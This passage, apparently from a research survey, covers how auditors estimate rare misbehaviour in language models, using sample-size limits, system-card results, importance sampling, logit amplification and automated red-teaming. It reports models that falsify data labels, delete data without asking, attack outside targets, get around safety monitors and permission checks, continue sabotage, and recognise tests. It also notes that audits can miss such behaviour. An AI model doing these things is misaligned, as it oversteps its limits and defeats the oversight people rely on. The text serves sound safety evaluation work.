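The limit for the Claude models assumes one run per scenario for 297 scenarios, and more runs would lower it for those particular scenarios. The limits differ by a factor of about 180, although all four results are zero.

The largest test used real coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Researchers kept each earlier conversation, had Astra write the next turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor graded the result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Nothing reached level 4, but 34 of the 54,218 tasks reached level 3, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. A test with 500 tasks would have had a 73% chance of finding no level 3 behaviour.

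The limit of one in 18,000 also holds only if the monitor would detect a misaligned plan. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, so the limit may not apply to other users.

An audit large enough to catch a behaviour in one model can be too small to catch it in an improved model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. At these rates, a 95% chance of catching at least one falsification would take seven runs for Sol and about 1,760 for Astra. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of finding none.

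Apollo then ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate of 0.17%, Apollo would have expected 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. Even so, Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

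A small test can easily miss a rare behaviour. UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack outside targets during a simulated security exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At that lower rate, a test of 100 runs would have a 67% chance of finding no attacks.

Some reports that a behaviour never occurred omit the number of runs. In one test, after a safety monitor blocked an action, researchers checked whether the model would try to get around the block. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and its successor, Astra, in none, but does not say how many runs there were. In 0.3% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol went further and exploited gaps in the monitor's configuration. To show that Astra does this less often, the researchers would need about 1,000 runs in which it never does.

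Rounded percentages can also mislead. In simulated workplaces, Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% with default settings and 0.3% with an added policy telling it when to ask for confirmation. The policy is unlikely to have caused disruption, so the 0.0% probably reflects a limited number of runs.

Monitoring of real use can cover far more replies than a test can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes internal monitoring that found no overtly malicious actions and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It also found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of completions has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test with 3,000 runs. The summary doesn't give the total number of completions, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the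 rate of malicious actions.

These limits all assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. UK AISI found that all four Claude models could reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data when asked. In Anthropic's results for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these results and notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it does change the behaviour being tested, more samples from the same test will lower the calculated limit without making it more relevant to real use. A capable model might also deliberately misbehave at a rate too low for an audit to detect.

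A count of zero can also depend on where the test starts. When UK AISI gave the models a task history in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and two of the other models did so 3% and 4% of the time. These rates don't measure how often a model would start sabotage by itself, but they show that a count of zero from an ordinary starting point is weak evidence of what a model will do from an unusual one, such as taking over a task from another model.

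### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues looked for harmful replies that a single sample would miss. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One request was for advice on how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They gave each request to five safety-trained chat models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, without adding any jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). Another model scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

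| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An auditor who used greedy decoding would have found one harmful reply from Olmo-3-7B and five from Llama-3.1-8B, and might have called both models safe. With repeated sampling, Olmo-3-7B gave harmful replies to more than 50 requests and Llama-3.1-8B to more than 230. The number of requests with a harmful reply rose steadily as the researchers drew more samples, so the switch from greedy decoding to temperature 1.0 cannot explain the whole increase.

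The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. An auditor who compares two models with only a few samples may therefore rank them incorrectly for a product that will receive the same request thousands of times.

With so many samples, even a very accurate judge could distort the results. If it wrongly called one harmless reply in 10,000 harmful, 63% of requests would show at least one false "harmful" reply. The actual error rate seems to be lower, because even if every harmful reply counted for Olmo-3-7B were a mistake, the judge would be wrong only about twice in 100,000 replies. At that rate, mistakes would affect about 18% of requests for any model, far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the judge makes mistakes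 equally often on both models' replies, which may not be true. It also leaves open how many of Olmo's harmful replies were real.

The results for Olmo-3-7B are especially relevant because Karouzos and colleagues measured the same model's diversity. The Instruct version kept only 34% of its base model's semantic diversity, but for nearly one request in five, repeated sampling produced replies that the judge classified as harmful. Unless most of those classifications were wrong, a model can lose much of its diversity and still produce rare harmful replies.

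This does not show that entropy collapse made the harmful replies rare or allowed them to persist. Angell and colleagues did not measure entropy or test the base models or the checkpoints between training stages. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which would make harmful replies rarer even if the model's other answers stayed as varied. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same requests to every Olmo checkpoint and compare changes in the harmful-reply rate with changes in entropy.

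The test also needed more than 3 million replies per model to cover only 313 requests. Even then, a request that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 samples could still have a harmful reply rate of up to about 0.03%. An auditor with access to a model's probabilities or weights may be able to estimate such rates with far fewer samples.

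## Estimating rare behaviours from probabilities and weights

Direct sampling takes so long because almost every reply is ordinary. An auditor with a model's probabilities or weights can instead sample from an altered model in which the behaviour is common, then calculate how common it is in the original. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for ordinary mistakes on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time, but a test with a few hundred questions rarely distinguishes them.

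### Importance sampling

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the audited model, called the target, gives reply $y$ to some prompt. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. In importance sampling, the auditor draws $n$ replies from another model, the proposal, which gives reply $y$ with probability $q(y)$. The estimate of the behaviour probability is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

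Each reply is weighted by $p/q$, so a reply that the proposal gives 5,000 times as often as the target does has a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every undesired reply that the target can.

The accuracy of a single estimate depends on the proposal distribution. In this invented example, the target model misbehaves in one reply in 10,000, and the misbehaviour takes two forms.

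| Reply | Target | Good proposal | Poor proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired, form 1 | 0.002% | 10% | 50% |
| Undesired, form 2 | 0.008% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary | 99.99% | 50% | 49.99% |

The good proposal makes both forms 5,000 times as common, so every undesired reply has a weight of 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples are undesired, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 4.5% of that rate. Direct sampling would need 5 million replies to be as precise.

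The poor proposal misbehaves just as often, but almost always in form 1, which has a weight of 0.00004, while form 2 has a weight of 0.8. In 95% of audits with 500 samples, form 2 never appears and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. If form 2 appears once, it adds 0.8/500, or 0.0016, which makes the estimate about 16 times the true rate. The estimates still average to the true rate over many audits, but hardly any single estimate is close to it. An auditor who saw 250 undesired replies, all with the same weight, would have no sign that anything was missing.

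### Proposals made by altering the target

Angell and colleagues create a proposal distribution by steering the target model, shifting its internal activations as it writes so that it refuses less often. Stronger steering produces harmful replies more often but moves the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights more variable. They therefore mix the steered model's token probabilities with the target's, or switch back to the target after the first few tokens. They tune the steering strength, mixture and switching point on a tenth of the test requests, then use the same settings for all the requests.

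On the 313 harmful requests described earlier, estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate rates of about 0.0001 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in two models, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates because direct counts are unreliable there. If a request's true rate of harmful replies is 0.0001, 10,000 direct samples have a 37% chance of containing none. The researchers excluded requests with a count of zero from the comparison. Some of their estimates are too low for any direct count to check, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4.

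Steering requires the weights, but importance sampling by itself requires only a suitable proposal and the probability that each model gives to the sampled replies. An auditor with log-probabilities and a similar but less safe model as the proposal could therefore use it without the weights.

Long replies make the weights less stable, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, weights over 200 tokens typically vary by a factor of about 4, and with a standard deviation of 0.3, by a factor of about 70. Switching back to the target avoids much of this problem, since every token after the switch has a ratio of 1.

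Switching may suit narrowed models especially well. In the aligned Llama models, the branching factor fell most over the first few tokens, and on the Countdown task, supplying a few tokens recovered many lost solutions. If fine-tuning has mainly made a behaviour unlikely to start, the proposal only has to change the opening. But if every step of the behaviour has become unlikely, the proposal has to differ from the target throughout, which makes the importance weights unstable. No one has tested importance sampling on models that differ only in entropy.

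A steering direction also needs examples of the behaviour, which can be hard to collect if the behaviour is very rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a copy of the target as the proposal. They train it with a substitute score that increases as a reply gets closer to the event, so training can start before the event has ever occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the target, and the software strengthens the penalty when a few samples start to dominate the estimate.

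They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently measured probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. But the estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, an average of 95% of estimates per event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The larger of the two models they tested, Gemma-2, had only 2.6 billion parameters.

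### Sampling only from the original model

Other methods don't use a proposal distribution. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample every token from the target but pause at intervals to shift computation towards promising partial replies.

Suppose an auditor starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses after a few tokens. If 990 look like refusals and 10 do not, the auditor can continue 500 copies from each group. The 500 refusals share a total weight of 0.99, and the 500 non-refusals share 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If five of the non-refusals end up harmful, the estimated rate of harmful replies is 5 × 0.00002, or 0.0001. At that rate, sampling 1,000 complete replies directly would have about a 10% chance of finding any harmful reply.

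Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the auditor groups the partial replies, though good grouping reduces its variance. They group by the model's internal activations, which requires the weights. In principle, an auditor could group by a score of the text instead, and would then only need to be able to continue partial replies. The auditor can also change the definition of the behaviour later and still get an unbiased estimate from the same samples, whereas a proposal designed for the old definition might rarely produce the newly defined behaviour.

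Narrowing could make this method less effective, because the method can only copy partial replies that have already appeared. If all harmful replies start with a token with a probability of 0.01%, a set of 1,000 partial replies has only about a 10% chance of including one that starts with that token. A steered proposal could raise the token's probability directly.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain to reach replies with unusual scores on a chosen measure through a series of small changes. At each step, the software cuts the reply at a random point, the model writes a new ending, and the software accepts or rejects the result with a probability that favours unusual scores. They run the chain with several strengths of this preference, then combine and reweight the samples to estimate how common each score is in ordinary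 output. They tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, looking for text with an unusually high reading age.

The method needs a score that changes gradually as a reply approaches the behaviour, and it must be able to restart the model partway through a reply. Yang, Mittal and colleagues found that the method never reached events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to its small steps, which make isolated kinds of reply hard to reach. A model with low output entropy would probably make the problem worse, because it would write nearly the same ending after each restart.

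### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

The methods so far estimate the rate of a behaviour that the auditor has already defined. Logit-difference amplification can help find behaviours that nobody thought to look for. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced it as a way to exaggerate what a training run changed. At each token, the software combines the logits from before and after training:

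$$u_{\text{amplified}} = u_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(u_{\text{after}} - u_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose training doubles a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% and leaves the other tokens in the same proportions. With $\alpha = 10$, the amplified probability is about 67%. The method requires next-token scores from the models before and after training, at least for the tokens that matter, and both models must share a tokenizer.

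Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 replies, and once in 30 with amplification.

Their experiment on OLMo 2 1B is more relevant to reinforcement learning. Before RLVR, the model refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples, but afterwards it complied about once in 100. After 5% of the training run, the model still did not comply in any of 50,000 ordinary samples, but it complied in one in 25 amplified samples. An auditor with early checkpoints could therefore have spotted the change long before it was visible in ordinary output.

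However, these samples used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95. As in the refusal example, those settings could have removed an unlikely opening, so the two zero counts do not show how rare compliance was in the model's full distribution. The example also comes from a single prompt.

The amplified rate is weak evidence of the original rate because it depends heavily on $\alpha$, so Goodfire recommends using the method to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are. Large values of $\alpha$ also make the text incoherent.

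General narrowing could interfere with amplification. If training doubled every logit, equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/2, then amplification with $\alpha = 1$ would triple the original logits, equivalent to a temperature of 1/3. The amplified model would repeat its most likely answers even more often, which could hide a small increase in an undesired behaviour.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning without generating text, which avoids the problem of incoherent output. It runs both versions on ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose logits rise most often after fine-tuning. On models with implanted biases, this identified more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions. The list can help an auditor decide what to test, but it doesn't estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

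### Measuring a suppressed behaviour by reversing a fine-tune

An auditor can also use the same difference between two models to undo a fine-tune. If training made an undesired behaviour rarer, moving the logits in the opposite direction should make it more common. The auditor can then measure the behaviour at these higher rates and extrapolate to the trained model, where it is rare.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the logits of Qwen3-4B with those of a version with refusals disabled. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the blend moved towards the original model, so they fitted a line to the blends with compliance below 50% and extended it.

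The 30-fold saving was measured on a narrower task than estimating a rate. The researchers took prompts on which the original model had never complied in 100 replies and tried to tell which would produce compliance at least once in 100,000. Their method ranked the prompts as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. It also did better than importance sampling, but the importance sampling used the version without refusals as its proposal, with none of the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made.

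ALE (short for "amplify, locate, estimate"), the method from Reichherzer and colleagues, needs two checkpoints and the full next-token probabilities of both. It combines the earlier model, $p_M$, with the fine-tuned model, $p_N$:

$$\ln p_\alpha = \ln p_M + \alpha\,(\ln p_M - \ln p_N) - \ln Z$$

Here $Z$ makes the token probabilities sum to 1. The formula gives the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = -1$ and the earlier model at $\alpha = 0$. Values above 0 extrapolate beyond the earlier model, and failures usually become more common.

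The next step is to choose an $\alpha$ at which failures are common but their rate has not started to level off. The researchers find it from the KL divergence between the amplified model and the earlier one, which they can estimate without judging any replies. They then judge one batch at the chosen value, $\alpha_*$. If the failure rate there is $P_*$ and the slope of its logarithm is $s$, the estimate for the model at $\beta$ is

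$$\hat{P}(\beta) = P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha_*)s}$$

The same batch gives the slope of the log failure rate with respect to $\alpha$. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so this slope equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of sampled failures rise with $\alpha$. Calculating it requires only the two models' token probabilities.

In the task of comparing secret passwords, 124 of 1,024 replies (12%) failed at $\alpha_* = 4.5$. If the slope were 1.5, the formula would give about 0.00014 for the earlier model and 0.00003 for the fine-tuned one.

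ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 test cases, with rates down to about 0.00001. The method also needed relatively little judging. Drawing 1,024 direct samples per case produced no failures in 30 of the 49 cases in a wider set. However, generating samples that are never judged adds to the compute ALE needs. For the short code expressions, it generated about 50,000 replies and judged about 14,000.

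All 41 cases had at least five failures in the direct count, so the success rate applies to failures that a very large direct sample could still find. Accuracy also depends on where the auditor measures, and only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three when the researchers moved $\alpha_*$ up by one unit. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line back to the fine-tuned model. An auditor cannot check this assumption without measuring the rare rate directly.

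General narrowing could break the method more seriously. If fine-tuning doubled every log-probability before rescaling, the amplified distribution at $\alpha = 1$ would give every token the same probability, so the model would write random text. The password example needed an $\alpha$ of 4.5, which was possible because its fine-tuning targeted one coding habit. A long reinforcement learning run that changed a model's whole style would be a much harder test. But a narrow model could help if it always failed in the same way, because the amplified model would then be more likely to reproduce that failure.

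### Failures that the amplified model never produces

A commenter on the post by Pernice and Aranguri gives an example of how extrapolation can fail. Suppose the audited model insults users with one word once in a million replies and with another word once in 100,000. If the less safe version uses only the rarer word, blending the two models makes only that word more common. The extrapolated rate of insults would then be one in a million, about a tenth of the true rate.

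Reichherzer and colleagues saw this problem in their tests on whole functions, where insecure code can take several forms. They measured coverage, the share of the fine-tuned model's known failures whose exact code also appeared among the amplified failures. For four of the 12 cases, the table gives each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match. The importance sampling estimates reuse ALE's batch.

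| Direct failure rate | Coverage | ALE | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.00019 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling was more accurate than ALE when coverage was good, but its estimate was 77 times too low when there was no coverage. ALE was nearly right in that case because it used the amplified failures only to estimate a trend, though the second and third rows show that this trend can also mislead. An auditor would not know the coverage, since measuring it requires a large set of real failures from the fine-tuned model. Calculating both estimates from the same batch is still useful, because a large gap between them means that at least one is inaccurate.

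More amplification does not improve the estimate. In a separate test, the researchers sampled at a higher $\alpha$ than ALE had chosen. Failures were frequent, but one important failing reply no longer appeared in the batch, and the importance sampling estimate for that case was 283 times too low.

### Judges, reasoning models and agents

All these methods estimate how often a judge would classify a reply as undesired, so their accuracy depends on the judge's. The judge's mistakes can be especially damaging in importance sampling. With the good proposal in the invented example, ordinary replies have a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them among 500 samples, that error adds 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate. ALE is less exposed to false alarms because it applies the judge to replies where failures are common, but failures that the judge misses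 would still lower its estimate.

An automatic test can measure the wrong thing. For one coding task in the ALE study, the security test was meant to catch programs that load dangerous data. At the two latest checkpoints, every failure in the direct count came from code that did not show this vulnerability. The code used the safe loading function but did not handle an error properly. Even an accurate estimate of that failure rate would not measure the security risk, so auditors should read some of the failures.

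Researchers have barely tested these estimators on reasoning models or agents. Angell and colleagues tested models that do not reason at length on single questions. The ALE experiments ran with the model's reasoning switched off and with limits of 48 tokens for the short expressions and 160 for the functions in the main task.

In theory, importance sampling extends to both reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight must include the probability of both the reasoning and the answer. For a conversation, Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user and multiplying the weights from every turn. But if the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, the weights over a 20,000-token task would typically vary by a factor of more than a million. Low entropy might help if the proposal and the target both put nearly all their probability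 on the same token at most positions. It would not help at the few positions where their most likely tokens differed, and the undesired behaviour may begin there.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

The estimators so far measure a behaviour on a fixed prompt, but a deployed model receives many prompts that no auditor has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the highest behaviour probability in a large set of prompts from a small sample. They convert each behaviour probability $r$ into a score,

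$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln r)$$

and assume that the share $S$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line at the top end:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The forecast comes from fitting a line to the ten highest scores and extending it. Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the riskiest prompt's surprise, $-\ln r$, by the same factor. Suppose the behaviour probability $r$ is 10⁻⁹ for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 1,000. The surprise has fallen by a third, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt is 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 prompts and about 0.2% among 100,000.

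To test this, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability that Claude models would give one fixed harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that accurate.

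The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the others missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those of a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

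The probability of one fixed answer is also a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled replies and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed one half. An auditor with only text could do the same, but would have to sample each prompt many times. When fewer than ten prompts produced the behaviour in 100 samples each, the researchers took 500 samples per prompt. If narrowing made the behaviour rarer, auditors would need even more samples. Importance sampling could reduce the number needed, and Angell and colleagues used their estimates from it to predict the worst case among reworded requests.

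The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the second assumption can fail. If one prompt in 100 million triggers a failure, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion real prompts would include about 100. Scores on ordinary prompts may not reveal these failures.

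They separate the forecast error into random noise, curvature in the top scores, and the effect of missing some kinds of prompt. They measured whether models started a reply with an offensive word. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Training can also improve the forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly divided the training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment, while blocking updates that would increase the risk. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when the model was trained only to lower the risk.

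Fine-tuning can therefore make a model safer without making its worst failures much more predictable. If fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour on ordinary prompts but not on a rare kind of prompt, a forecast based on ordinary prompts will underestimate the risk.

### When the reply is fixed and only the prompt varies

If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the only remaining uncertainty is which prompts trigger the behaviour. Using greedy decoding, Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often random prompts trigger a given token, allowing about 65,000 model runs for each.

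One approach, importance sampling over prompts, uses the model's gradients to find prompts that are likely to trigger the token. The other, activation extrapolation, records the model's final activations on ordinary prompts, splits each into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may trigger the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

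Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it can fail completely if the search finds no triggering prompt. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that do not need to find such prompts, because there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. For example, any practical search could miss a behaviour that depends on a secret password.

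*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with a series of thresholds. If each threshold keeps a tenth of the activations that passed the previous one, six thresholds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. After each threshold, the method slightly varies the surviving activations to produce new ones. It uses a model of ordinary activations to guide these changes, so the estimate will be wrong if that model is wrong.

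Their method was more accurate than recombination on two of three small models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor checking for a catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer recombination for that reason. Both methods need the weights. Both studies used tiny models, so there is no evidence yet that either method works on a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

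## Test inputs and red-teaming

When a full-sized chatbot has low output entropy, an auditor with a fixed budget should usually try new prompts instead of resampling old ones, provided the new prompts differ enough from one another. That is hard to guarantee when another language model writes the prompts, because fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of that model's outputs.

### More samples or more prompts

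Extra prompts help an auditor find a behaviour as well as estimate its average rate. Let $r(x)$ be the behaviour probability on prompt $x$. If an auditor picks one prompt at random and samples it $n$ times, the chance of missing the behaviour is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-r(x))^n\big]$$

If the auditor instead samples $n$ random prompts once each, the chance is

$$\big(1-\mathbb{E}_x[r(x)]\big)^n$$

By Jensen's inequality, the first is at least as large as the second. For two or more samples, they are equal only if the behaviour is equally likely on every prompt. The table gives the chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in 1% of all replies.

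| How the behaviour is spread | One prompt, 300 samples | 300 prompts, one sample each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of replies to every prompt | 95% | 95% |
| 10% of replies to one prompt in ten | 10% | 95% |
| Every reply to one prompt in 100 | 1% | 95% |

Narrowing can move a model down this table by making the replies to each prompt more alike, so that the model shows the behaviour almost always on some prompts and almost never on the rest. But if narrowing makes the behaviour much rarer on every prompt, an auditor who draws 300 samples will probably miss it with either strategy.

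Resampling is still useful once an auditor has found a risky prompt. Jones and colleagues point out that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few prompts most likely to produce an unwanted behaviour. Suppose 999 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour and one has a 10% chance. If users send each prompt equally often, that one prompt accounts for 99% of the expected cases. An auditor who has found it needs to sample it repeatedly to measure how often it produces the behaviour, and a user can also send it repeatedly.

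### Ordinary rewordings of the same request

A small change in wording can make a prompt risky. Angell and colleagues asked another chatbot, xAI's Grok-3, to write 25 rewordings of each of the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling test. It refused to reword four of them, which left 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. The rewordings generally kept the meaning and did not try to get around safety training. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each rewording.

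Rewording a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. For the six combinations of request and model listed in the paper, the probability of a harmful reply was at most 0.02% with the original wording and between 0.14% and 45% with the most harmful rewording. In one case, it rose from about 0.000013% to 28%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply in that case, an auditor would need about 23 million samples with the original wording but only 10 with the rewording.

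The exact size of these jumps is uncertain. Each rewording in the list was picked for having the highest of 25 estimates, which tends to exaggerate the difference. Importance sampling can also badly underestimate very low rates, such as those for some of the original wordings. However, when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies appeared sooner, at rates consistent with the estimates.

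An auditor who took one sample of each rewording would miss many of these shifts. If rewording raises a probability from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the auditor will almost certainly see a refusal both times. Adding more prompts therefore cannot fully replace the rare-event estimators. The researchers tested only fine-tuned models, so the experiment does not show whether fine-tuning made them more sensitive to wording.

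### Behaviours missing from default answers

A red team can also tell the model to behave differently, but fine-tuning may make such instructions less effective. Dierking and colleagues distinguish two kinds of narrowing. In default collapse, a model answers neutral prompts from a single perspective. In steerability loss, it becomes worse at taking another perspective when told to. Either can happen without the other.

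In experiments on cultural disagreements, each scenario had two possible actions, one for each side. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side, then described a side in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. A scenario counted as steerable only if, for both sides, the model gave the requested action the higher probability. The models were highly steerable at first, but by the end of supervised fine-tuning, Llama's steerability on new scenarios was close to zero. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side regardless of the prompt.

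To find out why steering failed, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which action matched a described perspective. The models usually failed this test on the same scenarios where steering failed, so only a small share of the loss in steerability came from cases where a model could identify the matching action but did not choose it. The researchers then fine-tuned the final Llama models on these matching questions alone. After a few updates, matching accuracy and steerability both rose from near zero to more than 90% on new scenarios. The models' default answers mostly stayed on the side favored by their earlier training.

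The quick recovery suggests that the models still had most of the ability. This is not conclusive, because the matching and steering prompts had similar wording, so the extra training may have taught the models to follow such prompts without restoring the ability. Free-form answers also suggest that some of the ability survived. Steerability declined later in these answers, and some models that no longer chose the other side's action could still argue for it in their own words, although they became worse at this with further training.

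A model with a steerability of zero can still take the requested action sometimes, because the test counts a scenario as a failure whenever that action is the less likely one. A model that chose the requested action 40% of the time in every scenario would fail them all, but an auditor would see that action within a few samples.

If training has removed a behaviour, a red team that finds nothing has reached the right conclusion. If training has only changed the default, a red team can bring the behaviour out by asking for it, and so can any user. The behaviour may also be one that no ordinary instruction brings out but a little more training does, and a red team that can only send prompts would miss it. That might be acceptable for a product that people use only through prompts, but not for an open-weight model or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. The Countdown experiments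 showed that supplying the start of an answer can also recover lost behaviour, so a red team should try both this and fine-tuning if its access allows.

These experiments trained on one side of legitimate disagreements, while developers usually train for many goals at once. Safety training is also meant to make models somewhat harder to steer toward harmful behaviour. The results therefore show what fine-tuning can do, but not how often deployed models retain behaviours that prompts cannot elicit.

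### Red-teaming models that repeat themselves

Writing enough varied prompts by hand is slow, so developers train language models to do it. They often reward the red-teaming model whenever its prompt makes the target misbehave, which can narrow the range of prompts it writes. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes automated red-teamers that often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that do not work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a red-teamer can do well on traditional diversity measures and still rely on a few tactics. To counter this, it has the model write several attacks in turn and rewards each one for succeeding and for differing in style from the earlier ones.

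In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much variety a red-teaming model can lose. Tava used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write attacks on a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, rewarding it only for success. Tava also retrained Phi-4-mini at intervals to refuse attacks that had worked. By the end of three runs, the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal had fallen by 37–39%, and the first attack's success rate on 26 test goals had risen from at most 4% to 58–85%.

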